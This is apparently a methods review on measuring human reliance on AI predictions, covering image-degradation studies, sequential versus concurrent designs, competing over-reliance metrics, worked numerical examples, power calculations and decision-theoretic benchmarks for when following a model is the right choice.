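More recent models have largely caught up with people. On the artificial distortions in *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark for vision models, the best models matched or slightly beat human observers. However, people still did better than every model on the strongest version of a distortion made of vertical lines.

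In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) asked four people with normal vision to name the object in greyscale photographs from 16 classes, at eight levels of blur. They saw each photograph for a fifth of a second. Chen also gave blurred photographs from the same benchmark to 14 vision-language models, which accept both pictures and text. Blur lowered the accuracy of all 14. Seven of them, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, lost about as much accuracy as the people did, and none tolerated more blur than people. Four people is a very small sample, and people might do better with unlimited time to look.

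Chen also measured whether models and people failed on the same photographs, on a scale where 0 means no more overlap than chance and 1 means identical failures. Pairs of people averaged 0.40, and a model paired with a person scored at most 0.35, so some current models share almost as many of a person's failures as another person would. Steyvers and colleagues argue that good advice should be as independent as possible of the person's own judgement. If so, a current model that hasn't been fine-tuned on blur may offer less help than its accuracy suggests, because it fails more often than chance would predict on the pictures people get wrong.

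Artificial blur on familiar objects is also a fairly easy test. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) studied blind and low-vision people's photographs of household products, which had blur, rotation and bad framing. Sighted people can recognise the products in the paper's examples, such as a particular flavour of tinned soup, but none of the four models tested identified them all fully and accurately. Those models are now old, but naming the exact product, unlike naming one of 16 classes, still requires reading the small print on the label. An experimenter who changes the list of answers therefore has to measure the model's accuracy again.

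### Missing knowledge instead of missing detail

A task can be hard even when the picture is sharp. Dodge and Karam used ten breeds of dog in the study that extended its noise range, so some participants may have failed because they couldn't see the dog and others because they didn't know the breed. For *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), they switched to classes such as elephant and flamingo, which neither people nor networks would find difficult without distortion, so mistakes on the distorted pictures had to come from the distortion.

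In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) studied missing knowledge on its own. They showed 96 English speakers handwritten digits, some in the familiar Arabic numerals and some in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each digit came with a network's label and, as an explanation, three similar examples from its training data. Participants had a chart of the printed symbols and used a five-point scale to rate how much they agreed that the label was correct.

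Participants recognised almost all of the network's correct labels for familiar digits and 90% for Kannada. They spotted 77% of its wrong labels for familiar digits but only 43% for Kannada. These percentages appear to leave out people who chose the midpoint of the scale. Participants spent about 15 seconds on a wrong label in either script, so the extra difficulty didn't make them look for longer. Their answers to a trust questionnaire didn't differ significantly between the scripts.

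Everyone in the study saw the explanatory examples, so the study can't show whether the examples helped. It also measured whether people could judge a label, not whether they would have adopted it as their own answer.

Missing knowledge probably affects people differently from missing detail. People can see when a picture is too distorted to read. In ImageNet-16H, their accuracy rose and fell with their stated confidence, so they had some idea of which pictures they were getting wrong. Someone who can't read Kannada sees every stroke of a sharp digit but doesn't know which differences between strokes matter, so they may accept a wrong label because it looks close enough. The Kannada participants had some sense of their uncertainty, since their ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, but their average rating for wrong labels was 3.15, slightly on the side of agreeing.

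If the person and the model get the same blurred file, both lack the same detail, and the model may have no real advantage. But a network trained on Kannada has been trained on information the participant lacks, which is a good reason to follow its predictions. An explanation could also teach the participant how a digit varies between writers, a lesson they could use on the next picture, whereas it couldn't restore detail lost to blurring.

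This comparison rests on separate studies with different tasks, so the explanation is only plausible. An experiment could test it by showing people familiar and unfamiliar digits, in both sharp and distorted versions, with the same model error rate in all four groups.

### Faults to look for

Some studies, such as the 2021 survey, use only one level of difficulty, so their results may hold only at that level. For example, people would gain nothing by copying the ten-pass VGG-19 at 80 degrees but would gain 19 points at 125 degrees. A researcher who tested only one of these levels would miss this difference, and couldn't tell whether a change in people's behaviour came from the harder pictures or from the model's growing advantage. Using several levels, with at least two versions of the model at each, would separate these causes.

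Another fault is choosing pictures based on how the model did on them. Ford and Keane used a network with an accuracy of about 96%, but 43% of the labels they showed were wrong. Experimenters have a good reason to do this, since a random sample would contain too few mistakes to study, but it changes the overall score. If people recognise 90% of correct labels and 43% of wrong ones, as with the Kannada digits, they judge 70% of labels correctly in this sample. They would score 88% if the sample had the network's real error rate. Seeing so many mistakes may also make people more suspicious than in ordinary use. Researchers should therefore report results separately for right and wrong predictions, and say what participants knew about the error rate.

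Selecting pictures that models already get right also causes problems. The blur test in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 100 pictures that both of the models compared had answered correctly when the pictures were clear. According to the paper, this may favour simple pictures, on which blur has little effect. Mild blur lowered one small model's accuracy by four percentage points but did not lower that of a larger version of the model.

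A third problem arises when the model gets a sharper picture than the person. In Chen's experiment, models given clean photographs and only a written description of the blur named 84 to 98% of objects correctly at a blur strength where people were at chance. Participants in a reliance study would do best to copy such a model, so a high rate of agreement would show only that they had worked this out. Giving the model a sharper image can be legitimate if the real system also has better data than its user, but then participants need to know that the model sees a sharper image.

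People and the model can accidentally be given slightly different images. In the first half of their experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, while the networks classified only the central 224 by 224 pixels. They corrected this in the second half. The easiest precaution is to save each degraded picture once, at the size the model needs, and give that file to both the participant and the model.

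## Measuring accuracy and reliance with and without the model

When participants see the model's prediction determines what an experimenter can measure. The 2021 survey used a concurrent design, with the labels on screen from the start. This design can't show how many agreements the models caused. In other designs, participants give extra answers, but being asked for them can change how people behave.

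### When participants see the prediction

In a sequential design, people answer alone, then see the model's prediction and may revise their answer. Sequential and concurrent designs can both include a no-model control, a set of trials in which people never see a prediction.

Of the 22 recent studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a sequential design and 4 a concurrent one (some used both). Their review left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so the concurrent design is probably more common in the wider literature than in this sample.

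The sequential design records the unaided answer, so the researcher can see each switch to the model's label. But as Tejeda and colleagues point out, many real systems show their recommendation immediately, because this simplifies the work and can save time. A sequential study of such a system may therefore measure reliance clearly, but under slightly different conditions from those in which people use the system.

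Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, compared the two orders directly. Trainee teachers read classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. One group of 80 made a judgement before seeing an AI recommendation, and another 80 saw the recommendation first. Half of the recommendations were misleading. On those, people who had judged first had 1.9 times the odds of a correct final answer. On the good recommendations, their odds were 0.82 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.13, so judging first may not have reduced accuracy, or may have reduced it considerably.

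Yan suggests that a first answer may give people something to compare the advice with, but may also commit them to their own view. If both happen, people will over-rely less and under-rely more in a sequential study than they would in a concurrent one.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed. With noisy images, Tejeda and colleagues found similar accuracy under both designs. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022) studied radiologists who saw an AI's findings either at the start or after making a provisional decision. Radiologists who decided first took no longer, but they found the AI less useful.

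Asking people for their own estimates first may have changed their behaviour in the third apartment-price experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. Participants estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard about the model. Those who could then see how the model worked corrected its mistakes better than similar participants had in the two earlier experiments. The researchers suspect that pricing the apartments without the model made people notice the odd ones, such as a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms.

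Their precaution of collecting every first estimate in advance is still useful, because a model's earlier predictions can influence the first answers people give later in a session. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with a model's prediction. One of the two models had been trained on far too many dengue cases. As people worked through that model's 60 cases, they chose dengue more and more often, even before they saw its prediction for the current patient.

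A sequential design also gives people a second look, and some would change their minds without any advice. In Yan's study, a third group never saw a recommendation but still went through a neutral review and gave a final answer, which shows how often people revise without advice. This check matters most when there are only two possible answers, because anyone who abandons an answer that the model disputes ends up agreeing with the model. With sixteen classes, someone who spontaneously changes their answer will usually choose a class other than the model's.

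### What a no-model control adds

A control can be a separate group. In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues assigned 252 of 1,250 participants to estimate apartment prices without a model. On ordinary apartments, people with a model made smaller errors than this control group. On one unusual apartment, for which the model's price was far too high, people with a model made smaller errors than the model but larger errors than the control group. Compared only with the model, these people would have appeared to do well, but the control group's smaller errors show that they would have done better without seeing its prediction.

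Participants can also serve as their own controls. In Tejeda and colleagues' concurrent experiment, each person classified 48 pictures with predictions and then 16 without, and did this four times. Each participant saw the pictures in a different random order, so the same picture appeared with a prediction for some people and without one for others. Comparing participants with themselves removes differences in skill between groups, but what they learn in the assisted trials can carry over to the unaided ones, especially since they saw the correct answer after every picture.

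Either kind of control shows how much the model changes average accuracy, but not which answers it changes. If seeing the model's predictions turns 24 wrong answers right and 5 right answers wrong, the control shows only the net gain of 19 correct answers.

### One hundred images

The measures are easiest to compare on a single set of answers. Suppose a person in a sequential study sorts 100 degraded images into sixteen classes. Alone, they get 40 right, and the model gets 60 right. Assume that they change an answer only when the model disagrees, and always to the model's label.

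| Before the person sees the prediction | Images | Switches to the model's label | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30 | – | 30 |
| Only the model right | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same label | 10 | – | 0 |
| Both wrong, different labels | 20 | 15 | 0 |

The person and the model initially agree on 40 images (30 right and 10 wrong) and disagree on the other 60. The usual measures follow from these counts:

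| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | correct first answers ÷ all images | 40/100 = 40% |
| Assisted accuracy | correct final answers ÷ all images | 59/100 = 59% |
| Accuracy gain | assisted accuracy − unaided accuracy | 19 points |
| Agreement | final answers equal to the model's ÷ all images | 84/100 = 84% |
| Switch rate | switches to the model's label ÷ initial disagreements | 44/60 = 73% |
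| Relative AI reliance | switches to a correct label ÷ images where only the model was right | 24/30 = 80% |
| Relative self-reliance | correct answers kept ÷ images where only the person was right | 5/10 = 50% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | correct final answers on initial disagreements ÷ initial disagreements | 29/60 = 48% |

Of the 84 matches behind the 84% agreement, 40 existed before the person saw any prediction. The switch rate leaves those matches out, but it doesn't measure whether the person switched on the right images. Someone who made 44 switches on the best possible images, accepting all 30 useful corrections and keeping all 10 of their own correct answers, would reach 70% accuracy. Someone who made 44 switches on the worst possible images would reach 44%. Both would have an agreement of 84% and a switch rate of 73%.

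In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) found that agreement rose without clear evidence of more reliance. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw advice from one, three or five AI models. Final answers matched a single model 80% of the time and the majority of five models 85% of the time. The switch rate rose from 33% to 40%, but none of the differences in this or the other reliance measures was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that reliance had not increased.

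The rise may simply have come from the majority of five models matching people's own first answers more often. In the formula for agreement from the start of this report, *q* + (1 − *q*) × *s*, *q* is the share of cases in which people already agreed with the advice. Calculated from the published averages, *q* is roughly 70% for one model and 75% for five.

Accuracy gain has a different weakness. Under the assumptions of the example, it equals

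gain = (share where only the model is right × relative AI reliance) − (share where only the person is right × (1 − relative self-reliance))

or 0.30 × 0.80 − 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.19. The two shares depend on the model and the images, and only the two reliance figures describe what the person does with advice. If the shares were reversed, so that only the model was right on 10 images and only the person on 30, the same habits would lower accuracy by 7 points. A large gain can therefore come from a good model in the hands of someone who uses it indiscriminately. In the example, the person would have scored 60% by copying every prediction, one point more than they managed by choosing.

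Some researchers still use the gain in accuracy. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes an outcome-oriented approach that measures only whether people with AI decide more accurately than people alone, without measuring over- or under-reliance. This may be enough to decide whether to install a particular system, but it gives little guidance on how to improve one.

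### Several meanings of over-reliance

Turning over-reliance and under-reliance into percentages requires a choice of which cases to count and what to divide them by, and researchers choose differently. The 100 images give four figures for over-reliance:

| What counts as over-reliance | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Switches from a correct answer to a wrong prediction | all initial disagreements | 5/60 = 8% |
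| Switches from a correct answer to a wrong prediction | images where only the person was right | 5/10 = 50% |
| All switches to a wrong prediction | initial disagreements where the model was wrong | 20/30 = 67% |
| All final answers that match a wrong prediction | images where the model was wrong | 30/40 = 75% |

The 8% follows the formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix. Von Felten and colleagues count the same 5 switches, but their measures compare them with the 10 images on which the person could have made that mistake. The 67% follows *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026). Of the four percentages, a concurrent study can directly calculate only the 75%, which includes 10 images on which the person would have made the same mistake alone.

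Under-reliance also depends on the denominator. The person rejects 6 correct predictions, which is 20% of the 30 images where only the model was right but 10% of all 60 disagreements. Dividing by all disagreements is hard to justify for either over-reliance or under-reliance, because the rate then depends on how many disagreements were of other kinds. For example, if the model and the person were both wrong in more disagreements, over-reliance would appear to fall even if people responded to the model in the same way.

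Image studies need to consider separately the cases where the person and the model disagree and are both wrong. Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance leave these cases out. According to Raees and Papangelis, Schemmer and colleagues introduced the two ratios in 2023 for a task with two possible answers, where a person and a model that are both wrong must have given the same answer. With sixteen classes, they often give different wrong answers, as they do for a fifth of the images in the example.

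Leaving out cases where both the person's first answer and the model's prediction are wrong can make the person seem better at judging predictions than they are. Relative AI reliance of 80% and relative self-reliance of 50% suggest some ability to tell good advice from bad, because the person follows 80% of useful corrections but only 50% of harmful ones. But when their first answer was wrong, they hardly distinguished between correct and incorrect predictions, following 24 of 30 correct ones (80%) and 15 of 20 incorrect ones (75%). Their apparent judgement about the model may mostly be confidence in first answers that happened to be right.

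The 15 switches from one wrong label to another don't affect accuracy in this example, but they could matter when some mistakes are worse than others. If a study publishes the five rows of counts, readers can calculate any measure they prefer.

Researchers have not agreed on a vocabulary either. Raees and Papangelis sort the studies into three traditions, which use different names for a switch from a wrong answer to a correct prediction: "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and, confusingly, "beneficial over-reliance". Ten studies follow the first tradition, ten the second and two the third. Of the 22 studies, 16 report accuracy, 13 over-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Agreement, switch rate and under-reliance are each reported in 8. Fewer studies report under-reliance than over-reliance, which is a concern because over-reliance is zero when people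 ignore the system completely.

### Weight of advice for numerical estimates

When people estimate a number, such as a price, they can move part of the way towards the model. Weight of advice measures how far they go:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

This measure of reliance is 0 for someone who keeps their initial estimate, 0.5 for someone who averages it with the model's prediction, and 1 for someone who adopts the prediction.

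Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues added weight of advice in their third experiment because the distance between a person's final estimate and the model's prediction doesn't show how much the prediction influenced the person. Suppose the model values an apartment at $1.2 million. One person estimates $0.8 million, then changes it to $1.1 million after seeing the prediction. Another estimates $1.1 million and doesn't change it. Both final estimates are $100,000 from the prediction, but the first person's weight of advice is 0.75 and the second person's is 0.

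The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and when the two are close, small changes in the final estimate change the weight a lot. Because it uses absolute distances, it also doesn't distinguish moving toward the prediction from moving away from it. A person who reacts to the $1.2 million prediction by cutting their estimate from $0.8 million to $0.4 million gets a weight of 1, the same as someone who adopts the prediction. Researchers should decide how to handle such cases before they see the data.

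Class labels have no distances between them, so the weight for a single image could only be 1 for a switch and 0 otherwise. The average weight over the initial disagreements is the switch rate. Confidence ratings can show smaller shifts. Tsuchiya and Baba collected them on a seven-point scale before and after the advice.

### Inferring the missing first answer

Tejeda and colleagues wanted to measure switching in a concurrent design, where people never give a first answer. They estimated what each person would probably have answered alone, based on that person's unaided accuracy on other images and other people's unaided accuracy on the same image.

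For every person and image, they estimate θ, the probability that the person would be right alone:

log(θ / (1 − θ)) = *k* × *a* − *d*

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the image's difficulty, and *k* is how strongly ability matters for that image. When *k* × *a* equals *d*, the person has an even chance of being right. Psychologists who design exams use similar formulas, called item-response models, to separate candidates' skill from the difficulty of the questions.

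The next step describes what happens when a prediction is on screen. The person forms an answer of their own, which the researcher never sees. If it matches the model's label, they keep it. If it doesn't, they switch to the model's label with probability *s* and otherwise stay with their own. When the model is right, the probability that the person gives its label is therefore

*P*(person gives the model's correct label) = θ + (1 − θ) × *s*

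In words, either the person would have known the answer anyway, or they wouldn't have and they switched. When the model is wrong, the person could still have arrived at its label alone, with a probability of *e*:

*P*(person gives the model's wrong label) = *e* + (1 − *e*) × *s*

Tejeda and colleagues assume that a person's wrong answers are spread evenly over the other classes, so with *L* classes, *e* = (1 − θ)/(*L* − 1).

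The 100 images show how this works. Suppose a concurrent study produced the same final answers. On the 60 images where the model is right, people agree with it 90% of the time (54 of 60), and the unaided trials suggest they would have been right on 50%. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80

This is the relative AI reliance that the sequential study measured directly, and the calculation never needed a first answer.

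The estimate is less accurate on the 40 images where the model is wrong. People agree with 75% of those predictions and would have been right alone on 25%. With sixteen classes, assuming evenly spread mistakes gives an *e* of 0.75/15, or 5%, and an *s* of about 0.74. The true figure is 0.67 (20 of 30). The estimate is too high because people and the model made the same mistake on 10 of the 40 images, five times as often as the assumption allows, and the formula counts most of those shared mistakes as switches. A distorted wolf-like shape that both people and networks tend to call a dog would cause this problem. Tejeda and colleagues mention that their model could be extended to allow for people's preferences among labels.

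In their full model, *s* depends on things the person can sense or see, namely their own confidence (three levels), the model's confidence (four bands) and the version of the network (three versions), which gives 36 switching probabilities. It does not depend directly on whether the prediction is right, since the person can't know that. The person's unaided confidence is also hidden from the researchers, so they infer it from θ, assuming that people tend to be more confident on images they are more likely to get right.

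Each participant worked with only one network, which leaves 12 probabilities to estimate per person from 192 assisted trials, or about 16 trials per probability if they were evenly spread. In many of those trials the person would have agreed with the model anyway. Because the data are so thin, Tejeda and colleagues estimate the probabilities for all participants together, assuming that individuals vary around a shared average. The fewer relevant trials a participant has, the closer their estimate is to the group average.

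The researchers fitted the model in two stages. They first used the unaided trials to estimate the abilities, the difficulties, and the most likely first answer and confidence level for every assisted trial. They then estimated the switching probabilities as if people had actually given those answers and confidence levels. This probably makes the final estimates look more certain than they are, because a first answer with an estimated probability of only 40% counts as much as a nearly certain one. On held-out answers, the model reproduced the main patterns but somewhat underestimated how much the predictions helped.

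To check the method, they ran a sequential experiment with different participants and found switching patterns of the same general shape. This is good evidence that the method can recover roughly when people switch. It doesn't establish that people switch the same amount in both designs, because an error in the model could hide a real difference or create a false one.

The method also needs enough unaided answers for each image. In this experiment, a median of 15 people classified each photograph without help. The method doesn't work if the control group sees different images, because the difficulty of the images shown to the assisted group would be unknown.

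### Repeated answers from the same people and images

Some people follow advice more readily than others, so answers from the same person tend to be similar. Answers about the same image also tend to be similar, and the analysis has to account for both.

A common solution is a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of interest while giving each participant, each image or both a separate adjustment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues adjusted for participants because some people consistently guess high and others low. An alternative, the generalised estimating equation, estimates the average effect and widens its margin of error to allow for similar answers from the same person. Yan used this method, grouping answers by participant.

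An analysis that adjusts only for differences between participants treats the images in the study as if they were the only ones of interest. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues deliberately showed everyone the same apartments, which reduced noise and made differences between groups easier to detect. But their conclusions about whether people notice a model's serious mistakes are based on two unusual apartments, and adding participants would not make those apartments representative.

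*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) adjusted for both. In its first experiment, 80 people judged whether each of 160 pairs of photographs showed the same person, with predictions that were right 92.5% of the time. The variance between face pairs was more than twice the variance between people (1.52 against 0.65, on the statistical model's logarithmic scale).

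Only 12 of the 160 predictions were wrong, so the 960 answers that the 80 participants gave after wrong predictions covered just 12 pairs. With that much variation between pairs, the odds of a correct answer after a wrong prediction would be uncertain by a factor of about two in either direction, even with an unlimited number of participants. Comparing two displays on the same pairs is easier, because a pair's difficulty affects both, but Kokje and colleagues still warn that their tests on wrong predictions may have lacked the power to detect a real effect.

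### How many people a study needs

The most informative measures of judgement use the fewest answers. In the 100-image example, relative self-reliance depends on only 10 images, and most studies will have fewer such images because their models make fewer mistakes.

Suppose researchers want to test whether an explanation raises relative self-reliance from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

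7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384

informative answers in each group. With 10 from each participant, that would be 39 people per group if all the answers were independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the number rises to 108. Doubling the session to 200 images would reduce it only to 93, because extra answers from the same people add less and less.

Now give participants a model that is wrong on 7.5% of images, as in the face-matching study, instead of 40%. If people still get a quarter of those images right alone, each person provides only about two informative answers per 100 images. The study then needs about 231 people per group, or 462 in total. The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had 309 participants on average. (The correlation is invented, and these figures ignore the similarity of answers about the same image, which would raise them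 further.)

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis with few relevant answers. It used only the 206 trials in which participants had initially disagreed with the AI, which came from 27 people, an average of fewer than eight each. People with more confidence in their first answer were less likely to adopt the AI's, but there were too few trials to tell whether this link differed between two kinds of support. The estimated ratio was 0.94, close to no difference, but the 95% interval ran from 0.56 to 1.59. If this result were reported only as "no significant difference", readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the two kinds of support work alike.

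Researchers can fill the small cells by showing more of the model's mistakes, as Ford and Keane did with handwritten digits. Von Felten and colleagues selected 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions from each of their models, although the models were right on 82% and 73% of test cases. This gave them enough cases to calculate both reliance ratios, but it carried the same risk of making people unusually suspicious.

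Comparisons between different kinds of people can be misleading even when the cells are large, because each participant's first answers determine which images count. Someone with excellent eyesight gets only the hardest images wrong, so their relative AI reliance is measured on those images alone. Someone with poorer eyesight also gets easier images wrong. If the first person switches more often, they may be more willing to take advice, or the images they were measured on may just have been harder to read. When researchers compare displays, random assignment largely avoids this problem, provided that the displays don't affect people's first answers. When they compare experts with novices, they need to compare switching on the same images.

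## Judging whether following the model was the right choice

Reliance measures grade a person's answer against the correct label, which the person couldn't see when choosing. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object that it can give identical decisions opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants have exactly the same details and the model makes the same prediction for both, but one repays and the other defaults. A loan officer who followed the model both times would be graded as relying on it appropriately once and inappropriately once.

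They prefer strategy-graded reliance, under which following the model is appropriate if it is more likely than the person to be right, whether or not it turns out to be right. In their example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure about a case, and the model is right 99.999% of the time. Following the model is sensible even if this is one of the rare cases it gets wrong.

The definition does not specify whose estimate of the chances counts. If the person's own estimate counts, someone with unreasonable faith in a bad model would be judged right to follow it. An experimenter therefore has to work out the chances from data, using only what the person could have known.

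### The rule for following

To be right as often as possible, a person should give the label that is most likely to be correct in light of the picture, the model's label and its confidence. When the person's label and the model's label differ, and no third label is more likely than both, the person should follow the model if

*P*(model's label is correct | all the evidence) > *P*(own label is correct | all the evidence)

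The evidence includes the disagreement itself, which should make both sides less sure. Suppose that, on pictures like this one, the model is right 75% of the time and the person alone 60%. There are sixteen classes, and the two make mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the wrong classes. For any particular pair of conflicting labels, the relative chances are

- model right: 0.75 × 0.40/15 = 0.0200
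- person right: 0.60 × 0.25/15 = 0.0100
- both wrong: 14 × (0.40/15) × (0.25/15) = 0.0062

Dividing each by their total gives 55%, 28% and 17%. The model is right in only 55% of disagreements, well below its usual 75%, but it is still twice as likely to be right as the person. If the model's usual chance of being right is *c* and the person's is *p*, the ratio of their chances after a disagreement is *c*(1 − *p*) / [*p*(1 − *c*)]. This is above 1 exactly when *c* is above *p*, so under these assumptions, following the model is the better choice whenever its usual chance of being right is higher than the person's.

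Both chances of being right, the person's and the model's, must be for the picture at hand. Someone who can clearly make out wheels in a picture labelled "dog" should keep their own answer, however accurate the model is on average. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who normally let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, where they know it gets the exposure wrong. The label matters too, since a "bear" label is worth trusting if the model almost never gives that label by mistake. A person who knows only the two average accuracies will either always follow the model or always follow their own judgment, and so can't beat the more accurate of the two.

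A model's displayed confidence is a poor guide to whether to follow it if that confidence doesn't match the model's accuracy. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023), in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, gave 135 people noisy pictures and one of three classifiers. Some people saw only the classifier's top label, and others saw its confidence in all sixteen classes. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14% with the best classifier but lowered them by 23% with the worst, where it also led people to change their answers more often. The worst classifier's confidence was also the furthest from its real accuracy. The researchers suspect this mismatch misled people, but they can't confirm it because they didn't vary the mismatch separately from accuracy.

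### When the image is unreadable

If the picture is so noisy that the person can only guess among the sixteen classes, their accuracy will be 6.25%. Suppose the model is still right 30% of the time, but its confidence doesn't vary in any useful way. The person should follow it every time, because 30% is better than 6.25% and nothing on the screen shows which predictions are wrong.

Over 1,000 pictures, this policy gives 300 correct answers, and the person follows all 700 of the model's mistakes. The over-reliance rate is therefore 100%, the worst possible. Relative self-reliance is zero, also the worst possible, because the person's blind guesses would have been right on about 44 of those 700 pictures, and the person gave up every one of those correct guesses to follow the model.

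They could lower their over-reliance to 50% by rejecting half of the predictions at random and guessing among the other fifteen classes. They would then get 150 answers right by following the model and about 23 by guessing, so their accuracy would fall from 30% to 17%. A researcher who ranked people by over-reliance would rate this strategy higher, even though it loses nearly half of the correct answers.

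An over-reliance rate is hard to interpret unless the researcher also knows how well the person could have told right predictions from wrong ones. Following a model blindly is still unjustified when the picture is readable.

### Four benchmarks

The 100-image example from the previous section shows what a person's accuracy can be compared with. The person scored 59% with the model's help, after initially disagreeing with it on 60 images. Suppose the experimenter also recorded whether each side's confidence was low or high:

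| Person's confidence | Model's confidence | Disagreements | Model right | Person right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 22 | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| High | High | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Low | Low | 20 | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| High | Low | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

The best policy available from the two confidence levels is to follow the model except when the person is confident and the model isn't. It gets 34 of the disagreements right. Adding the 30 images that both got right from the start gives 64%. The benchmarks are then:

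| Benchmark | Accuracy | What a person needs to know to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 40% | Nothing about the model |
| Always copying the model | 60% | That the model is better on average |
| Best policy from the two confidence levels | 64% | How often each side is right at each level |
| Perfect-selection bound | 70% | Which answer is correct on every image |

The perfect-selection bound counts an image as correct if either the person or the model got it right. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues, who calculated this bound for their noisy images in 2022, say that no person could have carried out the strategy it assumes, which is to pick the right answer whenever either has it. For example, to choose correctly on all 8 images where only the person was confident, someone would have to keep their own answer on 5 and take the model's on 1, even though confidence doesn't distinguish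 any of the 8 from the others.

The bound also counts lucky guesses. In the unreadable-image case, it is 1 − 0.9375 × 0.70, or 34.4%, although no policy for choosing between the labels can be expected to beat 30%. The extra 4.4 points come from blind guesses that were right when the model was wrong.

People can also exceed the bound, because it assumes that the final answer must be either the person's first label or the model's top label. When people see the model's probabilities for all sixteen classes, they may notice that its second choice fits the picture better than either label.

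The confidence policy is a fairer target, but an experimenter who picks the best policy after seeing the results will partly be fitting noise, especially in a group of only 8 images. It is safer to choose the policy on one set of answers and score it on another. Participants also have to learn the policy, which they can't do quickly without being told the correct answers.

Tejeda and colleagues instead ranked people's policies among randomly generated ones. A good rank is easier to get than it sounds, because many random policies make little sense, such as following the model mainly when its confidence is low. If each of the four rows in the 100-image example gets a random switching probability between 0 and 1, the person's 59% would beat about 97% of the resulting policies, yet it is still worse than copying the model every time.

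### Following too often and following at the wrong times

A person can fall short of the best policy by following the model too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong images. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two losses in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They start from a rational decision-maker who sees the same information as the person and chooses between the two labels. They then calculate how well that decision-maker could do while following the model exactly as often as the person did.

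In the example, the person followed the model on 44 of the 60 disagreements, and the best policy follows it on 52. Someone limited to 44 should spend them where the model's advantage is largest. That means all 32 images where the model is confident and 12 of the 20 where neither side is. The expected score is 62%. The shortfall of 5 points from 64% therefore divides as follows:

- reliance loss, from following too rarely: 64 − 62 = 2 points
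- discrimination loss, from following on the wrong images: 62 − 59 = 3 points

By this definition, the person under-relied on the model, because they followed it less often than the best policy would. Yet their final answers matched 75% of the model's wrong predictions, which is heavy over-reliance by the usual measure. Guo and colleagues point out the same contradiction in published work, where people score below the model, apparently because they ignore it too often, yet make most of their errors by accepting its mistakes.

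The distinction affects what a designer should try next. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. People followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning to trust the AI less would have helped little.

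The size of that loss depends on the benchmark. When almost every case is unique, nobody can calculate how often the AI is right "on cases like this one". Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat each case as its own category, so the ideal choice is whichever answer turned out to be right. This is again perfect selection, which makes people's judgement look worse than it was. They also grouped similar cases, which gives a more cautious benchmark, and report that their conclusions held.

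Good judgement about when to follow a model sometimes makes little difference. Guo and colleagues found that in Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the ideal decision-maker barely improved on copying it. Steyvers and Kumar likewise distinguish between people who fail to use a model's complementary strengths and tasks where the model has none.

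### When reliance and accuracy move apart

Two groups can reach the same accuracy with opposite habits. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no task and a model that is right 70% of the time. People start by following half of its predictions at random, which gives 50% accuracy. Two imagined changes to the display both raise accuracy to 60%. One makes people hesitant, so that they follow only 30% of predictions, and the other makes them compliant, so that they follow 90%:

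| Per 100 decisions | Hesitant people | Compliant people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions followed | 30 | 60 |
| Wrong predictions followed | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 30 | 0 |
| Correct predictions overridden | 40 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 60 | 60 |

The hesitant people catch every mistake the model makes but throw away 40 good predictions. The compliant people catch none. A study that reported only accuracy would call the two displays equally good. (Both groups would have done better still by copying the model.)

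How much people gain by following indiscriminately is easy to calculate. If they can't tell right predictions from wrong ones, follow a share *A* of them, and the model is right with probability *a*, their expected accuracy in a yes-or-no task is

(1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1) × *A*

When *a* is 70%, persuading people to follow 90% of predictions instead of 50% raises their accuracy from 50% to 66%. A confident tone of voice or a better-designed logo might be enough to persuade them.

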